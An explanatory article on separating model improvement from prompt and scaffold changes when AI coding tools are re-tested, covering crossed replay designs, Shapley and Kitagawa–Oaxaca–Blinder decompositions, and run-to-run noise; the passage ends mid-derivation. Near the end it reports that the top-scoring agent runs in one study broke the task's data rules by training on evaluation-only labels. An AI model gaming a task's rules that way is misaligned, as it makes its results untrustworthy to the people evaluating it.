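# Separating model improvement from prompt and scaffold changes in repeated evaluations of AI coding tools

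## What changes between two tests of the same coding tool

An AI coding tool, such as the well-known Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, uses a large language model to write, repair and test software. A developer describes a job in ordinary language, and the tool reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands until the job is done or it stops without finishing. Companies and researchers test these tools by counting how many of a fixed set of programming tasks they solve. Because the tools keep changing, the same people test them again some months later.

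When a coding tool's score changes between tests, the cause is often something other than the language model. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that users tend to blame the model when quality drops after an update to the software around it. People can make the same mistake when a score rises, by crediting a new model for an improvement that came from elsewhere.

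### One bug, followed through the tool

The web framework Django once had a small bug that let usernames end in a line break. It checked each name against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python matches both at the end of the text and just before a final line break. The fix replaced `$` in two places in one file with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the issue and the fix.

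Suppose a developer gives this issue to a coding tool. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, first assembles the prompt. The prompt starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the tool's maker (such as how to format an edit, or a rule to run the tests before finishing), followed by the wording of the task, which here is the bug report. The scaffold also adds a list of available tools, such as those for running a shell command, reading a file or editing one, and sends everything to the model.

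The model is the trained network. It can only produce text, so it cannot open a file itself. Instead, its reply contains a request, for example to run a three-line script that passes a name with a trailing line break to the username check. The scaffold runs the script in an isolated copy of the project and adds the output to the conversation. The check accepts the bad name, which confirms the bug. The model's next replies contain requests to read the file with the pattern in it, then change `$` to `\Z`, then run the script again. The scaffold stops when a reply contains no further request or time runs out, and the edited files are the tool's answer.

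Ben Sghaier and colleagues print a session like this from Qwen Code, a tool built for Alibaba's Qwen models. They point out that the scaffold resends the system prompt and all earlier reasoning, tool requests and results at every turn. One sentence in the system prompt can therefore affect every step of the repair. The scaffold also needs a way to shorten the history, because it keeps growing and the model can take in only a limited amount of text.

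Scaffolds do this very differently. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 scaffolds and found that they gave the model between zero and 37 tools to call and used seven distinct strategies for shortening the history. Terminus 2, described in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026), is near the simple end. It has no specialised tools, only a terminal window into which it types the keystrokes the model requests. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that GPT-4, now a very old model, solved 2.7% of one set of tasks in an early scaffold and 28.3% in a better one.

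Many authors say "harness" for scaffold, and many count the system prompt as part of it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an agent as a model plus a harness, and gives the harness six jobs: observation, context, control, action, state and verification. It is still useful to name the prompt separately, because a developer can rewrite it without changing the code. But the system prompt usually ships inside the scaffold, so a routine software update can change the prompt's wording without anyone outside the company noticing.

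The last thing that can change is the settings. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each next word is. Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning the model writes before it acts, and it can change scores substantially. Cursor, which makes a code editor and runs its own benchmark, lists the model Fable 5 at 64.2% on low effort and 72.9% on maximum effort, which costs about three times as much per task.

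A configuration is one exact combination of model, prompt, scaffold and settings. Configurations do not last long. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted an average of 12.4 releases a week for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, over about ten months. At that rate, a tool goes through more than 250 releases between a test in January and another in June.

### How a test turns into a score

The Django bug is also a test item in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The tool receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the repair, but not the tests that decide the result. The task counts as solved only if the tests that failed on the unrepaired code now pass and the tests that already passed still do. The second group catches repairs that break something else.

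OpenAI and the benchmark's original creators selected these 500 tasks in 2024, after 93 software developers had screened 1,699 candidates for vague descriptions and unfair tests. The developers estimated that about 91% of the 500 would take an engineer less than an hour. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the benchmark as limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

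The screening did not catch every flawed task. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, after auditing 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests or descriptions. In one, the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct repair fails unless the model guesses the name. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. Given only the task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the username repair described above, including the line numbers.

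These two defects affect a repeated test differently. An unfair test is equally unfair in January and in June, so it lowers both scores and does not, by itself, produce a rise. Leaked answers can produce a rise, because a newer model that has trained on more of them scores higher. That improvement does come from the model, but it reflects memory rather than skill.

Terminal-Bench, the other benchmark that comes up repeatedly in this field, tests whole jobs at a command line, such as compiling a program, training a small model or configuring a server. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks, each with a written instruction, a sealed software environment, a set of tests and a reference solution to prove that the task is possible. Unlike SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench keeps changing. Version 3.0 introduced 74 harder tasks, and the score of Fable 5, running in Claude Code, fell from 83.8% on version 2.1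 to 33.8% on version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench. The score fell because the tasks were harder, not because the model had become worse. Version 4.0 then dropped eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave every task the same eight-hour limit.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers number versions by how these changes affect old results. A change in the first digit means the tests need to be rerun, a change in the second means the old work only needs regrading, and a change in the third means the old results still stand. An evaluator comparing two scores has to check the version numbers before considering models or prompts.

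A few more terms are necessary. A run is one complete pass of a configuration over the task set. A wave is one round of testing in an evaluation repeated over time, and it may contain several runs. The usual score is pass@1, the probability that the tool solves a task in a single attempt, averaged over the tasks. With $N$ tasks, and a probability $p_i$ of solving task $i$ at one try,

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i .$$

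Evaluators can't observe $p_i$ directly, so they estimate it as the share of attempts that succeed. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, for example, averages three attempts per task.

Averaging the results of three attempts estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Allowing three attempts measures pass@3, where pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts and is always at least as high as pass@1. Suppose a tool solves one task 90% of the time and another 50% of the time. Its pass@1 is 70%. If the attempts are independent, its pass@3 is the average of $1-0.1^3$ and $1-0.5^3$, or about 94%. An evaluator who switched from pass@1 to pass@3 between waves would report a 24-point gain for an unchanged tool.

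### Why the rise does not identify its cause

Suppose a coding tool scores 40% in January and 52% in June on the same tasks, with the same grading, scaffold and settings. Between the two tests, its makers switched to a new model and rewrote the prompt.

Confounding is the situation in which two possible causes change together, so that nobody can tell their effects apart from the data. That is exactly the position here. Write $S(\text{model}, \text{prompt})$ for the score of a configuration. The evaluator knows two numbers:

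$$S(\text{old}, \text{January}) = 40, \qquad S(\text{new}, \text{June}) = 52 .$$

The new model with the January prompt might have scored 52, which would mean that rewriting the prompt added nothing to the new model's score. It might have scored 40, which would mean that the new model improved the score only with the rewritten prompt. Or it might have scored 56, which would mean that the new prompt lowered the new model's score. All three possibilities fit the two known scores equally well. A thousand more runs of these two configurations would fix the 40 and the 52 very precisely but leave the split between model and prompt as uncertain as before.

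Real evaluations often have this problem. Rombaut declined to benchmark the 13 scaffolds because scores mix the effects of the scaffold's design with those of the model's ability, the prompt, and incidental choices such as cost caps. He also criticises earlier research that compared the behaviour of two tools while one ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on DeepSeek-V3. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI warns that it significantly upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026. Anyone who compares a score from before that month with a newer model's score from after it is comparing two scaffolds as well as two models.

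### Three questions behind the 12 points

People who ask "did it get better?" may want to know quite different things.

A customer choosing whether to renew a subscription wants to know whether the product is better, regardless of which part improved it. January's whole configuration scored 40 and June's scored 52, so the product gained 12 points on these tasks, subject to run-to-run noise. Public rankings often compare whole configurations too. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 results list "Fable 5 (Claude Code)" and "GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex)", each a model and a scaffold together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says explicitly that evaluating an agent means evaluating both together.

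A team that has built its own system around the old model and the January prompt is in a different position. It wants to know what it would gain by changing nothing but the model. The relevant quantity is

$$S(\text{new}, \text{January}) - S(\text{old}, \text{January}),$$

and the evaluator never measured the first term. The published 12 points could be too high a forecast for this team, if the rewritten prompt supplied some of them, or too low, if the new prompt was holding the new model back.

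Another question, and the one most headlines imply, is whether the model itself is better, apart from any particular product. To answer it, both models need to run under the same conditions, preferably ones that nobody tuned to either model. SWE-bench has a "Bash Only" view for this purpose, in which every model works in the same small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Pi and colleagues likewise used Terminus 2 to compare successive versions of the models they were training. The result may not match what the team with the January prompt would see, because a prompt full of workarounds for the old model's bad habits may get in the way of a new model that does better on plain instructions.

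Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an evaluation involving database queries in which an Anthropic engineer found that a newer model beat an older one. The newer model tended to limit the number of rows each query returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the surrounding software. Once the engineer repaired the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. A team that had to keep using the defective software would still have benefited from switching models, but much of that benefit was not evidence that the newer model was more capable.

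Evaluators have four main controls for separating model improvement from prompt and scaffold changes. They can keep the base prompt constant, word for word, from wave to wave while the models change. They can keep the exact model version constant while the prompt or scaffold changes. They can run the same configuration on the tasks several times to see how much its score varies when nothing has changed. They can also record the model version, prompt, scaffold release, settings and task version behind the score at every wave.

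## Dividing a gain between the model and the prompt

An evaluator can start to divide the 12-point gain by running the old model with the June prompt and the new model with the January prompt, two configurations that the tool's makers never shipped. These runs are replays, meaning they pair a stored old prompt with a new model or a new prompt with an old one. Together with the two configurations already tested, they make a small crossed design, an evaluation that runs every model with every prompt. The scaffold, settings, tasks and grading stay the same across all four configurations.

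Suppose the old model scores 43% with the June prompt, and the new model scores 46% with the January prompt.

| | January prompt | June prompt | Prompting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 40 | 43 | +3 |
| **New model** | 46 | 52 | +6 |
| **Model effect** | +6 | +9 | |

The model effect is the change in score when only the model changes. It has two values, one for each prompt:

$$S(\text{new}, \text{January}) - S(\text{old}, \text{January}) = 46 - 40 = 6,$$
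$$S(\text{new}, \text{June}) - S(\text{old}, \text{June}) = 52 - 43 = 9.$$

The prompting effect is the change when only the prompt changes, and it also has two values, 3 points on the old model and 6 on the new one. The interaction is the part of the gain that appears only when the makers make both changes:

$$I = S(\text{new}, \text{June}) - S(\text{new}, \text{January}) - S(\text{old}, \text{June}) + S(\text{old}, \text{January}) = 52 - 46 - 43 + 40 = 3.$$

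The interaction is 3 points, which is the difference between the two model effects (9 − 6) and also between the two prompting effects (6 − 3). If it were zero, each change would add the same number of points with or without the other, and there would be only one way to divide the 12 points.

### Why the order matters

Two teams start with the same tool and make the same two changes in a different order, raising its score from 40 to 52. The first team replaces the model, which brings the score to 46, and then rewrites the prompt, so it credits each change with 6 points. The second team rewrites the prompt first, which brings the score to 43, and then replaces the model, so it credits the prompt with 3 points and the model with 9.

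It helps to look at single tasks. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and the tool always gets the same result on the same task. The twelve newly solved tasks might break down like this:

| Newly solved tasks | What it takes to solve them |
|---|---|
| 4 | The new model, with either prompt |
| 1 | The June prompt, with either model |
| 2 | Either change by itself |
| 5 | Both changes together |

The change made first gets credit for the two tasks that either change would have solved, and the change made second gets credit for the five that need both. The model is therefore credited with 4 + 2 = 6 points if it changes first and 4 + 5 = 9 if it changes second. The two results differ only in how they credit those seven tasks. More testing can't settle which is right, because there is no fact about which change solved a task that needed both.

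The interaction of 3 is the five tasks that need both changes minus the two that either change alone would solve. Other breakdowns fit the same four scores. For example, six tasks might need only the new model, three only the new prompt, and three both, with none that either change alone would solve. An evaluator who keeps the result of every task can distinguish these breakdowns, at least when the results are stable from run to run.

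Interactions can also be negative. The June prompt might add a rule, missing from the January prompt, to run the tests before finishing. If the new model runs the tests anyway, the rule helps only the old model. The benefits of the two changes then overlap, so each change appears to contribute more when it is counted first.

A negative interaction can appear even when neither change duplicates the other's effect. Suppose a tool solves 60% of its tasks, and a new model and a new prompt each halve the failures, whether or not the other has been introduced. Either one alone raises the score to 80%, and both together raise it to 90%. The new model therefore adds 20 percentage points if it is introduced first and 10 if it is introduced second, although it halves the failures in both cases. The interaction is −10 percentage points, but it disappears if each gain is measured as a proportion of the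 remaining failures. We can expect some of this shrinking near the top of any benchmark, because high-scoring tools have few failures left to fix.

### Averaging over both orders

A common answer is to average each change's gain over the two orders. The model gets (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5 points and the prompt gets (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. Each member gets the average of what they would add on joining, taken over every order in which the members could join. With only two changes, this splits the 3-point interaction equally, so the model gets 6 + 1.5 and the prompt gets 3 + 1.5.

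*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) applied the rule to a language model score that is the product of two factors: the share of answers that the grading software could read and the quality of those readable answers. After training, most of Qwen3-8B's improvement came from better answers. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B improved more, but a substantially larger share of their gains came from producing more readable answers.

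With the average, the two parts always add up to the whole gain, and nobody can change the result by choosing a convenient order. But a team choosing a model should not plan around 7.5 points, because switching models doesn't change the score by that amount with either prompt. A team that keeps its January prompt and switches to the new model gains 6 points, while a team already using the June prompt would lose 9 by going back to a cheaper old model.

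The average also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the changes. Suppose the June prompt contains two edits, and the extra 3 points appear only when the tool has the new model and both edits. If the evaluator counts the edits as two changes, the rule splits the 3 points equally among the model and the two edits. The scores are the same, but the model gets 7 points instead of 7.5.

Percentages are also confusing when one change lowers the score. If the new model had scored 56 with the January prompt, the model would have added 16 points and the prompt would have removed 4, for a gain of 12. As percentages, the model would account for 133% of the improvement and the prompt for −33%. These percentages are correct, but the points are much easier to understand. It is best to publish all four scores so that readers can calculate whichever share they need.

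### The same problem in demography and economics

Demographers met this problem long before there were coding tools. If two populations have different death rates, some of the gap may arise because one population is older, and some because people of the same age die at different rates. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, showed how to separate the two in *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* (1955). Let $w_k$ be the share of a population in age group $k$, and $r_k$ the death rate in that group. The gap between populations A and B is then

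$$R^A - R^B = \sum_k \frac{r_k^A + r_k^B}{2}\,(w_k^A - w_k^B) + \sum_k \frac{w_k^A + w_k^B}{2}\,(r_k^A - r_k^B).$$

The first sum is the part due to age, and the second is the part due to different rates at the same age. Kitagawa used simple averages of the two populations as weights, which gives the same answer as averaging over both orders. She also gave a three-part version that reports the interaction separately (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*).

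Economists arrived at a similar method in 1973, apparently without knowing of hers. Ronald Oaxaca, in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, and Alan Blinder, in *Wage Discrimination*, divided wage gaps into a part due to differences in workers' characteristics, such as education, and a part due to different pay for the same characteristics. The division depends on whether the economist uses men's or women's pay to value the characteristics, just as the division of the 12 points depends on which change comes first.

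Kitagawa's method and the Oaxaca–Blinder method are jointly called the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, although Oaxaca and Sierminska object that the two are identical only when the outcome is yes-or-no, the explanatory variables are all categorical, and the model is a simple linear one. Coding benchmarks often meet the first two conditions, since a task passes or fails and the evaluator can sort attempts into categories.

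*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) used this method to test whether a model trained on simulated environments scored higher simply because it used a code tool more often. Over eleven families of tests, the share of attempts that used the tool rose from 50.4% to 79.2%, but most of the gain came from better results among attempts with the same tool use. On one family, routing problems, the increase in tool use reduced the calculated gain, because the untrained model had averaged only 0.051 when it used the tool and 0.148 overall. This does not prove that the tool was harmful, since the untrained model may have used it badly or mainly on hard problems.

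The method is limited when a researcher can only rearrange existing results. Kitagawa could calculate what one population's death rate would be with the other's ages because she had the rates for every age group. An evaluator who has only the scores of 40 and 52 has no such breakdown. But while a demographer can't swap the ages of two populations, an evaluator can run the old model with the June prompt. The evaluator can then measure the missing scores instead of estimating them, which requires fewer assumptions.

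### A replay with 1,893 people

In the best-known replay experiment, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2025), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image model. They recruited participants online in December 2023 and, after removing incomplete and bad-faith entries, kept 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. Each person was randomly assigned to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting every prompt behind the scenes. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts at one of 15 target pictures, and the top fifth earned a bonus that tripled their pay.

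The researchers scored each image by its similarity to the target, using CLIP, a neural network that turns images into lists of numbers that software can compare. Because the same prompt can produce quite different pictures, they generated ten images per prompt and averaged the scores. People with DALL-E 3 (without the deliberate rewriting) scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations, and wrote prompts that were 24% longer.

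To measure how much of this came from the prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts from both groups on both models. They generated new images for all four combinations in March and June 2024, including the two they already had images for, so that an unannounced change to either model since December could not distort the comparison. A coding evaluator should likewise rerun the January configuration in June instead of comparing new replays with a stored score of 40.

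The table gives each combination's score relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts written for DALL-E 2** | 0 | +0.0084 |
| **Prompts written for DALL-E 3** | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The old prompts did better by 0.0084 when DALL-E 3 ran them, which is the model effect. The new prompts did better than the old ones by another 0.0079 on DALL-E 3, which is the prompting effect. (The two add up to 0.0163 because of rounding.) The paper credits 51% of the gain to the model and 48% to the prompts, or 49% in its abstract. This split is the source of the claim that half the benefit of a better model comes from better prompting.

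These percentages depend on changing the model first. The paper does not give the shares for the opposite order, but they can be calculated from its four scores. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 raised DALL-E 2's score by only 0.0020, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). If the prompt changes first, it accounts for 0.0020 of the gain and the model for the remaining 0.0144.

| Method | Model's share | Prompts' share |
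|---|---|---|
| Model changes first (published) | 51% | 48% |
| Prompt changes first (recalculation) | 88% | 12% |
| Average of both orders (recalculation) | 70% | 30% |

The interaction is 0.0164 − 0.0084 − 0.0020 = 0.0060, or about 37% of the whole gain. How it is divided between the model and the prompt affects their shares more than the choice of similarity measure does. Jahani and colleagues put the model's share at 54% with another measure, DreamSim, and at 43% with scores standardised for each picture and attempt.

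The recalculated shares are only as reliable as the 0.0020, which is quite uncertain. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 0.0034, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.005 to 0.009. That range includes 0.0079, so the two prompting effects may not differ, even though only one is significant. A better test would compare the model's gain on the new prompts (0.0144) with its gain on the old ones (0.0084). Each prompt ran on both models, so differences between skilled and unskilled writers cancel out. This is probably why the model effect has a p-value below $10^{-8}$, while the prompting effect, which is almost as large but compares different people, has a p-value of 0.024. A coding evaluator can gain precision in a similar way by running every prompt on the same tasks with both models, although an interaction combines the noise of four scores and so takes more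 runs to detect than a simple difference.

The replay result calls for caution for two other reasons. Before the experiment, the researchers had listed the replay as something they might explore, not as a test of a stated hypothesis. They also could not completely switch off prompt rewriting in DALL-E 3. GPT-4 altered 59% of the prompts in the group meant to have no rewriting, despite a hidden instruction to use them as written. So the text that reached the image model sometimes varied even though the replay held constant what people typed.

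Prompt rewriting could matter a good deal, because it did harm in this experiment. In the group where GPT-4 rewrote prompts freely, the advantage over DALL-E 2 was only 0.0069, 58% smaller than without rewriting. GPT-4 often added details that were not in the target picture. A scaffold that edits the base prompt before sending it would be the equivalent in a coding tool. The evaluator would need to store the text that reached the model to know what the replay held constant.

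### Does adaptation belong to the model?

There is a good argument for crediting the model with all of the 0.0164, rather than treating prompting as a rival cause. People were randomly assigned to a model, so having DALL-E 3 caused the whole difference between the groups, including the longer prompts. In mediation analysis, which studies how a cause produces its effect, 0.0084 is the model's direct effect and 0.0079 is its indirect effect through what people wrote. People with DALL-E 3 wrote more because the model responded to more detail, while the same detail did little on DALL-E 2.

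The argument applies less easily to the coding tool. Both groups in the experiment had ten attempts to adapt to their model, so the prompting effect measures adaptation to DALL-E 3 beyond what people managed with DALL-E 2 in the same number of attempts. The coding tool's June prompt had five more months of work than the January prompt, and its makers would probably have improved it in that time even without a new model. To match the experiment, they would need a second team to spend those five months improving the prompt for the old model, which hardly any company will pay for.

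The old model's score with the June prompt is an easier guide to obtain, though an imperfect one. In the invented example it was 43, so 3 points of the prompt's improvement were available without the new model, and it would be odd to credit the new model with them. The 3 points of interaction were available only with the new model, so the case for crediting it with those is much stronger. Still, an engineer may have thought of a generally useful instruction only after watching the new model work, and evaluators can't tell that from the four scores.

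Adaptation also takes time and skill, and customers who don't do it miss the benefit. The sensible figures for someone deciding whether to upgrade are 6 points for the new model alone and 12 for the new model with a rewritten prompt, considered alongside the effort of rewriting. They can make that decision without dividing the gain between the model and the prompt.

### From images to code

The percentages from the image experiment should not be applied to coding tools. An image model gets information about the target only from the prompt, so a longer description supplies what is missing. A coding tool may find missing information itself by opening files, running tests and reading error messages. The participants were also ordinary people writing new prompts for 25 minutes, whereas specialists tune a coding tool's system prompt over months. Jahani and colleagues studied only one change of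 model and left programming to future research.

They do suggest that their theoretical framework may apply to other fields, including code. In it, the quality of a result is

$$Q = 1 - e^{-\theta s x},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's capacity, $s$ the user's skill and $x$ the effort put into the prompt. Each unit of effort costs $k$, and users choose the effort that gives them the best balance of quality and cost, $x^* = \ln(\theta s/k)/(\theta s)$. The paper states that this effort rises when the model improves. Under the formula, however, it rises only while $\theta s$ is less than about 2.7 times $k$. When effort is cheap, which the paper also assumes, a better model leads people to make less effort. With a skill of 1, a cost of 0.05 and a capacity that rises from 0.5 to 0.8, effort falls from 4.6 to 3.5. The model effect is then about +0.075 and the prompting effect about −0.037. So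 the evidence that people adapt usefully to a better model comes from the experiment, and the framework gives little reason to expect the same in programming.

No published study seems to have done the full replay on code, with prompts adapted to an old and a new model and all four combinations tested. Several have done part of it. *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,749 prompts for 48 programming problems from 80 beginners, who wrote them while working with one code model, and then ran the prompts on five models. This compares models on stored prompts, but no new prompts were written for the other models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) tested the same general prompting techniques on older and newer models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, asking them to write single functions. It did not test prompts adapted to each model.

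*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) tested Skills, which are files of instructions that coding agents read before working on a project and are closer to a coding tool's real prompt. It ran the same agents with old and new versions of these files. The new version raised the rate at which Devstral, an open model for coding agents, took the required action by 36 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose 19 points, from 62%. The same change in text produced nearly twice the gain on Devstral, though Sonnet had less room to improve and its failures fell by half. The study measured whether agents did what the new instructions required, which favours the new instructions and does not show that agents solved more programming tasks.

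Replaying old prompts on newer code can make the prompts look worse than they were. The study ran both versions of the file on the project as it stood after the update, so the old file might direct the agent to something that no longer existed, such as a changelog that had since been renamed. On the 62 of 80 tasks where everything named in the old file still existed, the average gain was 22 points, compared with 23 on all the tasks, so outdated references explained very little of the gain.

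*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that prompts for code can suit one model better than another. The study took four small models and collected problems where letting the model reason at length changed whether its answer was right. A larger model used these cases to write short advice, such as to check the types of values before predicting what a program will do. Advice based on a model's own mistakes raised its score by an average of 3.5 points, compared with 1.3 points for advice based on another model's mistakes. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the gains were closer, at 3.6 and 2.7 points. The result shows that a prompt's effect on coding tasks can depend on the model, but not how large this interaction is when a coding tool moves to a newer model, because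 the models tested were all from the same period and answered in one go, without tools.

Scaffolds can produce interactions too. In a controlled comparison in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), replacing one model with a stronger one raised the score by 0.0095 in the coding agent pi but by only 0.0003 in OpenCode, on the same task with the same budget. On public leaderboards, an apparent interaction may instead come from other differences between entries. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) warns that entries under the same label can differ in scaffold version, prompt or number of attempts allowed.

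Sometimes an old prompt works well on a new model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a team that had to move a question-answering system from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The team tried adapting its prompt by hand and with automatic tools, but no new version was clearly better than the original. Some of the automatically adapted prompts led to fewer wrong answers on the team's own test, mainly because the model more often replied that it did not know. On a second test, accuracy fell.

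## What repeated runs can and cannot settle

Unlike the four exact scores in the invented example, real scores vary between runs. An evaluator who runs the January configuration twice on the same tasks might get 40% the first time and 42% the second. Before dividing a gain between the model and the prompt, the evaluator needs to know how much of it could be luck.

### Why identical configurations score differently

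Some of the variation between runs is deliberate. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature 0, the least random setting, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply.

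Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, because computers round numbers as they add them. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation at temperature 0 to the way servers process requests from many customers in batches. The batch size can change the order of the additions, so a busy server and a quiet one may calculate slightly different probabilities for the same prompt. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks.

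Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company's engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size didn't affect the results, all 1,000 replies matched. The change slowed the server, and people who test a model through someone else's service usually can't make it.

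A small difference in wording matters more in a coding tool, because the scaffold sends all the earlier text back to the model at every turn. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows two runs of one Django task at temperature 0. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. The first run searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

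Lowering the temperature delays the point where two runs diverge but does not prevent them from diverging. With DeepSWE-preview, a Qwen model trained further for coding, the median first difference between two runs was at token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0.

A comparison of two prompts would still involve luck even if the model were perfectly repeatable. Changing a few words of the prompt would lead the model to take different steps on many tasks, and some of those attempts would succeed or fail by chance. Repeating the runs would produce the same lucky or unlucky score each time.

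### How much scores vary

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models in two scaffolds, at each model's usual temperature and at temperature 0. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a configuration's best and worst run was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. A team that ran the benchmark once before and once after an edit that had no effect could therefore have reported a gain of several points.

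The table gives each configuration's average score and its standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical run falls from the average.

| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
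| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairs, and in three the standard deviation at temperature 0 was above 1.5 points. Temperature 0 also cut DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it changes the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. It is better to test at the temperature customers will use and average several runs.

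The size of the variation depends on how predictable each task is. If the tool solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a run's score is given by

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i).$$

Tasks that the tool always solves or never solves add nothing to this sum, while tasks that it solves half the time add the most. So a tool can have a small standard deviation because it consistently fails. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests improvements to qualities of code such as speed, GPT-4.1 in a simple scaffold scored 0.0 in all five runs.

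The formula also gives the expected number of results that change between identical runs. Two runs disagree on task $i$ with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies that they disagree on about 112 tasks. *WatchPoint* (2026) found a lower but still substantial rate on web development tasks at temperature 0, where 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. A list of "newly solved" tasks from one run of each configuration will contain many that changed by chance.

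Smaller benchmarks are noisier. If the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 were as unpredictable as those 500, the standard deviation would be about 3.6 points instead of 1.5. It can be much larger. When *AgentSWE* (2026) evaluated the same agents repeatedly, the standard deviation was 14.5 on its TerminalBench test and 7.8 on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer.

Newer models' scores vary too. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of 32 web applications graded from 0 to 1, reports a standard deviation of only 0.004 for Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The last two models' scores differ by 0.001, which is well within the noise. An evaluator can't safely use a standard deviation measured on another model or benchmark.

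Luck matters even more on a single task, where it can't average out across hundreds of results. *Identical Runs, Different Results* tested coding agents on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The study ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores. When two agents using the same model were compared on three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

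Reporting the best run would have been even worse, because the seven highest scores came from runs that broke the task's data rules. Ten of the 312 runs broke these rules, for example by training on labelled data meant only for evaluation, and the averages above exclude all ten.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator runs two configurations $n$ times each, and both have a run-to-run standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average of $n$ runs has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$. The standard error of the measured gain, which is its typical distance from the true gain, is therefore

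$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

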